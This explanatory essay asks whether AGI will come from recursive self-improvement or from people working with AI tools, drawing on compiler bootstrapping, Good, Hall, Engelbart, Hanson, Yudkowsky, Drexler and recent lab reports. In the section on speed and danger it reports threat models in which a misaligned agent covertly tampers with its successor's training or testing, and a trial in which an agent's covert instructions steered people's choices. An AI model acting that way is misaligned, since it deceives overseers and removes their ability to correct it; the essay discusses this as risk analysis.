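# Will AGI be built by self-improving AI or by people working with AI tools?

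## The two routes and how they differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build it in the next decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might come after AGI. AI developers already use their current systems to help build the next ones, but it is unclear whether people using AI tools or AI systems improving themselves will do the last of the work.

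AGI could be built through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same, without people directing the work. A team of people and AI systems could also build it, with the people choosing the goals and judging the results while the AI systems do part or most of the work. AI systems may write nearly all the code in both cases, but the two routes differ in who decides what to build and whether it worked.

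Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. OpenAI allows for a weaker form that occurs "even while people remain involved", a phrase quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Genewein and colleagues also count AI systems that curate training data for the next generation, which they think is plausibly happening already. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) called improvement "direct" when the system makes all the modifications itself and "indirect" when a human scientist and an AI program make them together. He doubted that the indirect kind, as practised so far, counted as self-improvement, since the scientists themselves stay the same. If curating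 training data counts, AI has been improving itself for a while, so whether self-improving AI will build AGI is an open question only under the strict definition.

### The steps of building a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a very large neural network, made up of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes until the network predicts text or solves problems well. Building one takes many kinds of work. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, attempts a full inventory and lists more than sixty tasks in six categories. Six broad steps are enough to show what it would mean for a machine to take over this work.

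The work begins with choosing which ability to improve, which idea deserves an expensive experiment, and how to divide the compute (the processing power for training, testing and running AI systems). People who do this well have research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. An AI system has taken over this step only when it picks the idea itself and the work goes ahead, not when it gives a manager ten ideas to choose from.

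The next step is preparing training data. For years, people did this by collecting text from the internet and paying experts to write demonstrations. An AI system does this step when it generates the text, filters out bad material, or attempts problems whose answers a program can check, so that the next model learns from the successful attempts. In the coding step, an AI system's role can range from finishing a programmer's line to turning a one-sentence request into a tested program.

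In training, a computer does the arithmetic on either route. The human work is watching the run, which can take three months or more, and noticing and fixing problems. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task with software tools, can read the logs instead of an engineer. Testing involves writing exams for the model, running them and summarising the results, all of which an agent can also do. The last step is judging the results, which means deciding whether a gain is real, whether to repeat the experiment at a hundred times the cost, and whether the model is fit to release. A machine does this step when its decision is final.

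AI systems are much better at some of these steps than at others. According to OpenAI figures from November 2026, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and web search, rates AI autonomy on a scale from one to five. Running experiments and deploying models reach four, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm is rated two, or three at most.

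People and AI can also share a single step. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. One agent can write code and another can check it while a person still decides whether to weaken the monitoring of both. So the fact that AI wrote the code is weaker evidence than it seems of which route a company is on.

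### Good's argument

Writers on this subject usually start with the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains an argument of a few lines, which goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
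2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The inference from the definition to better machines is fairly safe, but the explosion also requires each machine to be better than its maker at designing, by enough to keep the process going. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, without stating this assumption. According to Yampolskiy, the philosopher David Chalmers made it explicit by assuming that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. If they bring smaller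 and smaller increases instead, the machines keep improving, but the improvement levels off.

A bigger problem with using Good's argument to predict the route to AGI is that it starts with a machine already past AGI, one that outdoes every human being at everything intellectual. The argument doesn't address who built that machine, so someone could accept all of it and still expect people to build the first AGI. Genewein and colleagues likewise discuss recursive improvement as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, not as a way of getting to AGI. Good himself thought that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and people in imagination, which sounds like a description of the two working together.

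### What early versions can do for later ones

The argument that bears on the route starts earlier, with AI systems that are useful and far from ultraintelligent. It is a case of bootstrapping, which means using an early version of a tool to build a later version of the same tool, as programmers do when a compiler compiles itself. People have put it in different ways. The version of Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, has two parts: AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they improve, and this workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. Spelled out as premises, the general argument is:

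1. AI development consists of tasks.
2. Early AI systems can do some of those tasks.
3. When they do, the next system arrives sooner or turns out better.
4. The next system can do more of the tasks than the last one could.

AI systems can clearly do some of the tasks. The claim that they can do more each time has held up recently. Chan and colleagues note that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, while in 2023 they managed tasks that take a few seconds. Epoch AI concedes that future systems might make progress by methods that look nothing like present research, which a list of tasks drawn from human work would miss.

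The weakest premise is that AI's help makes the next system arrive sooner. Doing one task faster doesn't speed up the project if another task is holding it up. Anthropic ran into this when its engineers began merging far more code than before and human review became the new bottleneck.

Even if all four premises are true, it follows only that AI systems will do a growing share of the work of building AI systems, not that they will eventually do all of it. The share could keep rising without ever passing 80%, for example if AI did 40% of the work in one generation, then 60%, 70%, 75% and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before.

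Computer chips are a real example of the same point. Chan and colleagues mention them as an older feedback loop, where better chips run better chip-design software and the software helps to produce better chips. All four premises hold here: chip design consists of tasks, computers do some of them, this speeds up the next chip, and the next chip supports software that does more. Yet after decades of this, chip companies still employ many engineers. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may differ in how much the present generation contributes to the next, as AI systems substitute for people on more and more of the work. That may well be right, but it is a claim beyond the four premises.

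People will be out of the process altogether only if AI systems become able to do every task that matters, including choosing directions and judging results, and the people in charge let them do so. Pistillo and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of a complete handover, which requires AI agents to have the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions without human involvement.

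### A scale with four steps

Four arrangements cover most of the range between a programmer who asks a chatbot for help and a laboratory with no people in it.

| Arrangement | What AI systems do | What people do | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use tools | Speed up parts of a task | Drive the work and check everything | Human-machine team |
| People delegate execution | Carry out whole tasks to a specification | Specify the tasks, review the results, fit them together | Human-machine team |
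| People only set direction | Plan, run and interpret a whole line of research | Choose the goal, accept or reject the outcome | Human-machine team |
| Nobody sets direction | Choose the goals and judge the results as well | Nothing the process depends on | Recursive self-improvement |

Anthropic illustrates this progression with an employee's career. A newcomer hears that the export button is broken and fixes it. A more experienced employee is asked to find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. Senior employees decide what the team should build next quarter. An AI system that fixes the button is doing delegated execution, and one that investigates the network is moving towards the arrangement in which people only set direction. Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, begins only after people also give up deciding what to build next.

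Other scales put their top boundary in a similar place. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI "leads", but a person still supervises and approves. In *ZGCM-1*, the highest level begins when the system identifies its own research objectives. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, has five levels. Even at the top level, where an agent runs experiments in a loop, a person steers and the agent never sets the research direction independently.

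The scale in *AutoResearch AI* (2026) gives more weight to checking. At one of its middle levels, AI can carry out long stretches of research, but people keep the authority to verify and accept the findings. This emphasis is useful because a person who picks the goal but cannot tell whether the AI met it directs little of the work. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had covert instructions to favour. A company where people approve every decision could therefore be closer to the bottom row of the table than its formal structure suggests.

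A whole company doesn't fit on one row of the table either. Pistillo and colleagues warn that averages can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task, while people remain involved in most of the others. Overall, the leading developers are somewhere in the middle of the table. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy.

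### Route, speed and danger

People who argue about this often conflate three questions: which route reaches AGI first, how fast AI progresses, and how dangerous it is.

AI research is intellectual work, so once people working with AI tools have built an AGI, it can presumably do most of that research, and recursive self-improvement might start soon afterwards. For self-improvement to produce AGI first, a system must be able to run all of AI development while still falling short of skilled people in many other fields. Chan and colleagues give reasons to take that possibility seriously. AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own work and a strong motive to automate it. But choosing research directions might require broad judgement that such a system would lack. A team might also do nine-tenths of the work and leave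 the rest to AI, in which case people who predicted either route would probably claim to have been right.

Speed is a separate matter, since a team of people using AI tools could in principle go very fast. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by pace alone, as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Epoch AI points out that one could begin well before full automation because AI would already be giving researchers so much help. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* uses separate labels for speed and capability. A "3x AI" triples the pace of research labour, while AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task has a different name.

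Progress could also be slow in a laboratory without people. Chan and colleagues list four frictions: diminishing returns as the easy discoveries run out, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. Full automation removes only the third. Genewein and colleagues explain that a self-improvement loop could produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, so that in theory the quantity reaches infinity in finite time. They add that in finite systems friction normally slows growth long before that, producing an S-shaped curve, and nobody knows at what point automated AI research would slow. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

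Pistillo and colleagues say the risk of losing control does not depend on recursive self-improvement. An AI agent whose aims differ from its developers' could tamper with the training or testing of its successor while people are still nominally in charge, because they check so little of what the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues also think full self-improvement would greatly increase the risk, since covert actions would be harder to spot and people would have less time to respond. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly argue that fairly limited systems can pose difficult control problems when they operate at sufficient scale or feed into important decisions.

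Speed adds more danger in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues observe that in computer security, attack and defence could both move at machine speed. In biology, AI might accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one person at a time.

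## Compilers that compile themselves

A computer's processor runs machine code, which consists of very simple instructions that people find slow and tedious to write. Programmers therefore write in a programming language, and a compiler translates their text into machine code. The compiler is itself a program, and its developers often write it in the language it translates. They then need a compiler for that language before they can run the one they have written.

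Developers write the first version of such a compiler in another language. For Rust, they used OCaml, according to *Bootstrapping the Compiler*, a guide for people who work on the Rust compiler. They abandoned the OCaml version long ago, and the only way to build a modern Rust compiler is with a slightly older one. In this form of bootstrapping, people write the newer version, and the older compiler only translates it.

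Go, a programming language from Google, made the same move later in its life. Its first compiler was written in C, mainly for bootstrapping, according to *Go in Go*, a talk by Pike (2015), one of the language's designers. To replace the C code, one of Pike's colleagues wrote a tool that translated the compiler line by line into what Pike called bad Go, with the help of rewriting rules that people wrote by hand. Go's release notes for version 1.5 describe the result as "in effect the same program in a different language".

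The translated code also ran at about a tenth of the old speed until people measured where the time was going and fixed most of the problems, partly with other tools. One change to a debugging library made the whole program 15% faster. Builds still took about twice as long in the released version as they had before.

The developers thought this was worth it because the new compiler was easier to work on. Pike describes the code as cleaner and easier to test, and says that it became easier to add support for new kinds of processor. The team was also planning a new back end, the part of a compiler that produces the machine code. The new back end would allow much more optimisation, and it was much easier to write in Go than in C. So the compiler helped with its own successor by making its developers more productive.

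### A worked example

Suppose a team has a plain compiler, which translates correctly but doesn't try to produce fast machine code. The team writes the source code of an optimising compiler, which looks for faster ways to get the same result, such as doing a calculation once instead of a thousand times. The team then puts this source code through a compiler three times. The timings are invented.

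| Pass | Compiler that does the translating | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plain compiler | Unimportant here | Version A, which optimises other programs but runs slowly itself |
| 2 | Version A | 60 seconds | Version B, which does exactly what A does in half the time |
| 3 | Version B | 30 seconds | Version C, which is identical to B |

Version A's source text contains all the optimising tricks, but the plain compiler turned that text into inefficient machine code. When A compiles the same text, it applies the tricks to its own code for the first time and produces B. Further passes bring no more gains. A and B follow the same procedure at different speeds, so they must produce the same output from the same text, as long as nothing random enters the translation. Since A's output was B, B's output is another copy of B, and a hundredth pass would still take 30 seconds.

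Rust's developers use this fact as a check. An earlier compiler translates the current source text, and the resulting compiler translates the same text again. The Rust guide calls the next stage "the same-result test". A difference there would presumably mean something had gone wrong.

Go's developers achieved a gain of this kind in 2023 by applying one of the Go compiler's optimisation techniques to the compiler itself. The technique uses a record of how a program runs to optimise the parts that run most often. Builds became up to 6% faster, largely for this reason, according to the Go 1.21 release notes. The improvement from this step was 2–4%, according to the Go Blog. Repeating the step would probably achieve very little, since the faster compiler contains the same techniques.

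The gain stops because the compiler's source code hasn't changed. People devised every optimisation in it, and running those optimisations faster doesn't produce new ones. To get from 30 seconds to 20, somebody has to think of another one and add it to the code.

There is an exception, which Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, works through. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for warning about the dangers of AI, imagines a compiler with so many possible optimisations to try that it runs out of time and applies whichever ones it has found. A faster version of this compiler gets through more of them, so its output really is better. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, and suppose (unrealistically, as Yudkowsky admits) that each increase in speed pays off at the same rate. The next pass then adds a fifth of 20%, the one after adds a fifth of that, and so on:

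20% + 4% + 0.8% + 0.16% + … = 25%

The compiler keeps improving, but it never gets more than 25% faster than it was at the start. If each gain were half the size of the one before, the total gain would be 40%. The total is finite if the ratio of each gain to the one before is fixed below one. If the ratio is one or more, the total grows for as long as that ratio holds.

Yudkowsky's compiler is a problem for a common explanation of recursive self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025), an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a system that improves itself from one that also improves its ability to improve itself, and claims that in the latter case each step yields exponentially more than the last. But gains grow only if that ability improves by enough at each step. The compiler does improve its ability to improve itself, yet each step yields a fifth as much as the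 last.

### Chiang's argument

The science fiction author Ted Chiang compared AI to compilers in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 New Yorker essay. According to *Is recursive self-improvement possible?*, an overview by the educational site AISafety.info, Chiang puts AI systems in the same class as compilers, which can improve themselves through bootstrapping but only up to a point.

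*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a blogger's reply to Chiang's essay, includes some of his other arguments. Chiang sees no reason to believe that someone with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350, as people who expect an intelligence explosion assume. He also imagines an AI program that is as capable as an average human programmer but runs a hundred times faster. Running it for a year, he says, would be like locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with one programming task.

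The locked room illustrates the same point as versions A and B in the example. Extra speed gets the same work done sooner, but it does not obviously turn an average programmer into a brilliant one. The analogy leaves out a lot about AI development, though, because nobody has to run a single program in isolation. A company could run something closer to a research institute, with thousands of copies that try different ideas, share their results and read what other people publish.

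### Hall and the bootstrap fallacy

The difference between a lone worker and an institute is central to an earlier paper, *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007). Hall doesn't discuss compilers, but he examines the same pattern of early gains followed by a stop. By 2007, AI researchers had spent decades building learning programs that improved for a while and then stopped. Many had concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and they called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy".

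The most relevant of these programs is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It used rules of thumb, including rules for inventing and changing rules. Yudkowsky recounts that it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. EURISKO became champion of a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. But its improvements to itself led to fewer and fewer further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat was helping to weed out its bad rules. Unlike a compiler, which stalls because it can't alter its own method, EURISKO stalled despite being able to alter a good part of its method.

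Hall asks whether there is some level of capability, which he calls universality, at which a program can improve itself without limit. He takes three objections seriously. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. Individual people don't undergo runaway self-improvement either. Finally, a system learns quickly by making strong assumptions about what it will find, and those assumptions limit what it can learn.

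Hall, however, points out that past failure is weak evidence of impossibility. Engineers have never built a factory that can reproduce itself, yet living cells reproduce themselves all the time. Evolution is also a kind of search, and if searches always stopped making progress, it should have stopped at single-celled life.

Hall is most convinced by an argument about science. An individual scientist has a limited memory, gets set in their ways and eventually dies, but the scientific community has none of these limits and no obvious upper bound on what it can learn. If people can build a machine as capable as a human scientist, they can build a community of them. Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible but requires a whole community of AI systems at the level of research scientists, so it would start more slowly than some writers feared.

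This is a good answer to the claim that self-improvement always stalls, because science hasn't stalled. It is weaker evidence that machines could keep improving at a steady rate on their own. Science has grown by adding people, and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper on how to measure AI progress, cites research by Bloom and colleagues that found research effort rising and research productivity declining across a range of industries, products and firms.

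Hall's reasons for expecting a slow start have also weakened. He thought early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. Programming has turned out to be one of the things AI systems do best. A community of machines may also form quickly once one machine exists, because, as Yampolskiy notes, people can copy software instantly.

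### The reply to Chiang

The obvious reply to Chiang is that an AI system can rewrite the source text. A compiler must preserve a program's behaviour and can change only its speed. It does not understand what the program is for, so it cannot design one that does the job better. A capable AI system does not have these limits. After the third pass in the worked example, it could read the source text, think of a new optimisation and add it, and the next version might take 20 seconds. If the AI system is working on its own successor, that successor could be better at finding improvements.

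According to AISafety.info's overview, the "source text" of a present AI system includes the code that defines the network's architecture and the code for collecting training data, as well as the numbers in the neural network. An AI system could therefore improve its successor without understanding what each number does, which people don't understand either. Some agents already edit their own code. *Self-hosted Compilers and Bootstrapped AI* (2023), a post on Matt Rickard's blog, compares self-compiling compilers to AI models trained on data that earlier models generated. The comparison understates the AI case, because new training data changes what the next model can do, whereas compiling the same text again changes nothing after the second pass.

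But not every rewrite makes an AI system better at research. A system that finds a way to run itself at half the cost has done roughly what version A did. Its developers can afford twice as many copies, which is valuable, but each copy is no better at research than before. If the system instead finds a training method that makes its successor better at finding training methods, it has done something no compiler does. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that a change to one component doesn't necessarily improve a system's general research ability.

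Yampolskiy presents an argument that this can't happen. Informally, the argument is that a program that can produce a more intelligent program must already have been as capable as the one it produced. That seems wrong, or at least seems to depend on a strange meaning of "capable". Programmers who are mediocre at chess have written programs that beat every human player. In principle, they could have played just as well by following the program's instructions by hand, given enough time, but nobody would call them great chess players for that.

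The blogger who replied to Chiang argues that the steps can be small. Perhaps nobody with an IQ of 300 could produce someone with an IQ of 350, but producing someone with an IQ of 301 is easier to imagine, and 50 such steps would reach 350. This works if every step adds a full point. If the first step adds one point and each later step adds a fifth as much as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's example, 50 steps add only about 1.25 points.

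### What would keep the gains coming

The size of the later steps therefore matters more than whether the system can rewrite itself. *From Grind to Grasp* offers a useful measure of this, called "recursive gain". A system has positive recursive gain when it helps build a successor that takes less work to improve by a similar amount, or that improves more with the same resources. The paper counts the process as recursive self-improvement only if these gains continue from one system to the next.

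Suppose one AI system needs 1,000 experiments to find a 10% improvement in training, and the successor it helps to build needs only 800 to find another 10%. That is a positive recursive gain. If the next system needs 900, the gain has turned negative, even though each of the three systems is better than the one it replaced and a chart of their capabilities would look like steady progress.

The third system might need more experiments because the easy discoveries have gone, so each generation has to get better at research faster than the research gets harder. Even if it doesn't, *From Grind to Grasp* explains that progress can accelerate while each improvement takes more work, provided that enough extra work gets done in the same time. A laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments a day will make discoveries faster even if each one takes three times as many experiments. But then the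 speed depends on a growing supply of compute as well as on cleverer systems. The blogger considers compute the main "intelligence knob", and it has certainly been an important one. Yampolskiy wouldn't count adding compute as recursive improvement, because a system that gets more memory of the same type has not become better at improving itself. To count, it would have to invent a faster type of memory.

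The system, or someone, also has to recognise an improvement. Compiler developers can do this easily by checking that a program's behaviour is unchanged and timing how long it takes. There may be no such test for a general AI system, since a change can make it better at some things and worse at others. Yampolskiy asks how anyone would compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, and adds that nobody has worked out how a system could test for intelligence above its own level. He also worries that small errors, harmless at first and hard to detect, could build up over generations until the system misjudges its successors or breaks down. Compilers, too, can pass on hidden flaws.

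None of this shows that the gains would stop. A 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy puts the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion, who have to explain why machine design has the feedback an explosion would need. That seems fair, but anyone who says that AI must stall because compilers do also has to show that AI systems share the limitation that makes compilers stall. Compilers stall because they can't change what a program does, and AI systems that write software clearly can.

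Compilers are better evidence for the modest claim that early versions of a tool can help people build later ones. The Go team accepted a slower compiler because it would make the next one easier to write. The compiler in the worked example gets stuck at 30 seconds when left to itself, but real compilers have kept improving because programmers keep changing their source code. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that AI agents, people and automated tests could carry out recursive improvement together, with no single AI rewriting itself.

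Compilers never replaced the programmers who decide what the next compiler should do, but nobody ever gave a compiler that job. Their history is therefore weak evidence about whether AI systems that can at least attempt the job could replace programmers.

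## Arguments about who will do the building

Long before AI systems could write programs, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart tried to build a team that would keep improving its own tools. He set out his plan at the Stanford Research Institute in 1962, and the computer mouse, his most famous invention, was a small part of it.

Engelbart wanted to use computers to make people better at intellectual work, and he recommended starting with programmers. A small group of researchers would build aids for programming, such as software that answers questions about other programs. The researchers would be programmers themselves, so they could use each aid to build the next, a process Engelbart called bootstrapping. Once this worked, one group would go on making tools for researchers, while another turned the results into products for everyone else. Engelbart thought the research could probably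 keep building on itself indefinitely. He wanted to improve people's training and working methods along with the machines.

In 1968 Engelbart's laboratory showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text that the web later used. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

### Why Engelbart's loop didn't run away

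*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson exchanged in late 2008. They argued about whether one small group could use AI to overtake the rest of the world, but much of what they wrote also bears on who will build AGI.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses a set of tools to improve one another and keeps the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to enter and dominate most industries. He agreed that tools can improve together very quickly when each greatly helps improve the next. But such bursts usually run out, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

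Engelbart came closer to trying this than anyone else Hanson knew of. He understood very early what computer tools would look like, and he had a skilled team working on them for years. Yet the tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he could have seen modern software. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed where UberTool would fail.

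Yudkowsky thought the problem was that Engelbart's tools did little to help with the difficult part of the work. Cutting and pasting is quicker than retyping, but a writer's main job is to think of good sentences and good arguments. If Engelbart expected better writing tools to raise productivity by 20%, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Similarly, his tools could help researchers type up their ideas for the next computer system, but they didn't improve the brains that produced those ideas.

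The laboratory also depended on the outside world for most of its progress, including its chips and electricity. Yudkowsky calculated that if a group makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up the total by 0.5%. The further gains from that improvement would also soon shrink. If a 50% boost leads to another 10% and then another 1%, the group ends up about 67% more productive, which is too little to compete with a world that has a thousand times as many brains. He thought it would be "a different story" if the tool were a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual labour.

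According to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, human progress in general isn't recursive because people pass on knowledge and infrastructure but are born with the same brains as their ancestors fifty thousand years ago. Eventually, a new discovery would require more knowledge than anyone could acquire in a lifetime. Specialisation already partly overcomes this limit, since nobody knows everything that goes into a modern computer chip. An unchanged brain also matters less if the tools can do some of the thinking.

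Yudkowsky's explanation counts against teams with AI tools less than it seems to, because current AI systems, unlike a word processor, can suggest an experiment, write the code for it and interpret the results. Improving these systems therefore improves some of the thinking that goes into the next version, even though the people on the team have the same brains as before.

Hanson's explanation is harder to apply to AI. Perhaps thousands of copies of an AI system could supply the thousands of small insights, much as Hall's community of machine scientists would. Many such insights come from users, who discover a tool's faults by doing real work with it, and the users of AI research tools could be other AI systems.

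### An economy that improves itself

Some writers think that machines have long helped to improve machines, with the whole economy taking part. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding points out that people have always used the latest tools to build the next ones, and that human ingenuity is only one part of the process. Engineers in almost every field depend on calculations that no person could do, so superhuman abilities already help to build new machines. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who argued in 2010 that superhuman intelligences are all around us, by which he meant groups of people who work together using software and huge online stores of knowledge.

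Naam's main example was Intel, where the feedback loop between chips and chip-design software did not lead to runaway growth. Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger, and so did Google's growth in revenue, staff and servers. Naam concluded that other forces tend to slow a positive feedback loop.

A company's growth is a poor measure of how productive its designers are. Intel's sales could slow because most people who want a computer already have one, even if its designers are getting more productive every year. The amount of design work each improvement took would be more informative.

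Vinding also doubts that a shortage of software engineers is the main limit on AI progress. If a million times as many agents suddenly started writing better software, hardware production and energy would soon become the bottlenecks. Speeding up AI would then mean speeding up the whole economy, which nearly everyone already works on in some way.

This is a good reason to doubt that AI would improve explosively overnight. It is a weaker reason to think that people will direct the work, because the people who make chips and run power stations don't decide how the next AI system will work. A laboratory with no human researchers might still have to wait years for a new data centre.

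Yampolskiy reports Hall's related suggestion that an AI system would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to try to improve itself, since it couldn't compete with a company like Intel. This sounds right for a single system working alone, but is less convincing for thousands of AI systems working inside the company that makes them.

### Drexler's case for automating the tasks

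Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, also thinks that improvement happens across a large system, but he expects machines to do much more of it. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) treats AI improvement as an ordinary task in which one AI system rewrites a second to produce a third, and a chosen measure determines what counts as better. The aim could be a smarter system, or a smaller one that can still learn just as well. The system doing the rewriting doesn't have to modify itself. Developers can also save copies and return to an earlier one to try a different path.

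Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, developed this into an argument about the route to very capable AI:

1. AI research and development consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, making benchmarks and designing chips.
2. None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything.
3. AI tools can therefore take over the tasks one by one, and each time they do, it becomes quicker to develop better tools.
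4. A single agent that had all of these abilities and rewrote itself would be harder to build, and would not do the work any better.
5. So automating research tasks is a more direct path to very fast AI progress than building a self-modifying agent.

In support of the fourth step, Drexler points out that drawing a boundary around a complicated system doesn't make its contents simpler. He also thinks central development has a big advantage over a system that learns only from its own experience. A company that makes self-driving cars can collect data from millions of miles of driving a day, train a better driving program and send it to every car. AI companies mostly work this way too, releasing a fixed version of a model and training its successor separately.

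The second step is true, but it matters less than one might have expected in 2019. Developers now give many different research tasks to the same general-purpose model, which can write code, read papers and analyse results. Drexler acknowledges in a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, that language models have this kind of generality. He describes them as interfaces that can understand requests and use other tools, and argues that a whole system can be general even if no single tool in it is.

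That essay also gives a good example of how much automating a dull task can matter. To train a neural network, a computer has to work out how a small change to each of the network's numbers would affect its errors. Researchers once derived the formulas for this by hand for each family of models, which was slow and led to mistakes. Programs such as Theano then automated the derivation. Drexler credits this automation, large datasets and faster chips with starting the deep learning revolution. He adds that removing a single bottleneck usually brings only a modest gain, while removing all of them would be revolutionary.

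Drexler only partly supports the view that human-machine teams will build AGI. He expects machines to automate AI research more and more completely, and thinks that basic research could be safe and effective with relatively little human guidance. A collection of tools that builds its own successor without human direction is recursively self-improving, just as a single agent would be. Drexler mainly objects to the idea of one entity that rewrites itself. In his account, people stay in charge only if they keep making the strategic decisions, which he thinks they will have good reason to do.

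### The case for co-improvement

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, want developers to aim for what they call co-improvement, in which people do research jointly with AI systems built to collaborate (*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, 2025). People and AI would work together on everything from choosing problems to running experiments and analysing errors. Weston and Foerster argue that this would lead to superintelligence faster and more safely than AI that improves itself.

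Their argument for "safer" is that people who take part in every step have more opportunities to steer the research, whereas an AI system working alone might pursue a badly specified goal that leaves out what people need. This seems right as long as the people understand the research well enough to steer it.

Weston and Foerster argue that collaboration would be faster because people and AI systems are good at different things, and AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself fully. They also note that AI got better at coding because developers put a lot of effort into it, so the same should work for research collaboration. They list past breakthroughs as examples of what better collaboration could speed up, such as AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, and ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures it was trained on. Human researchers found each of these advances only after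 a great deal of effort and many dead ends.

But Weston and Foerster give no measurements, and the history doesn't compare the two routes, because people made breakthroughs slowly at a time when AI could not have made them alone. Finding out which route is faster would require giving the same research problems, compute and deadline to a team of people using AI tools and to an AI system working by itself.

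The argument that people and AI have different strengths may also eventually fail, since Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more ways. Yampolskiy similarly argued that mixed teams had been very successful in chess and theorem proving, and that it would be surprising if they had no advantage in designing AI. But a human partner presumably adds less as the machine gets stronger, and might eventually slow it down.

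Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. They also want people to remain necessary to all decision-making. Both outcomes are possible if people choose not to let the system work alone. But people would then be necessary only because a rule or agreement required them, since the research could by then go on without them.

### The seed AI argument

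A seed AI is an initial AI system that people build, and that then does the remaining work by improving itself. Yudkowsky argues that the important difference from Engelbart's laboratory is that an improvement can make the improver itself more intelligent. A seed AI that improves its own reasoning gets better at finding the next improvement, whereas a better mouse doesn't make an engineer better at inventing.

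Yudkowsky thought that AI self-improvement would probably not be gradual. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he wrote that it should "either flatline or blow up", because steady progress would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. This fits the arithmetic in his example of a self-improving compiler.

However, that arithmetic describes AI working without people. If people keep adding ideas, a loop that would otherwise die out can still multiply their work. Suppose ten human ideas a year make the AI tools good enough to find five more, those five lead to two or three more, and so on. The total is about 20 ideas a year for as long as people supply their ten, so progress is steady without any fine balance.

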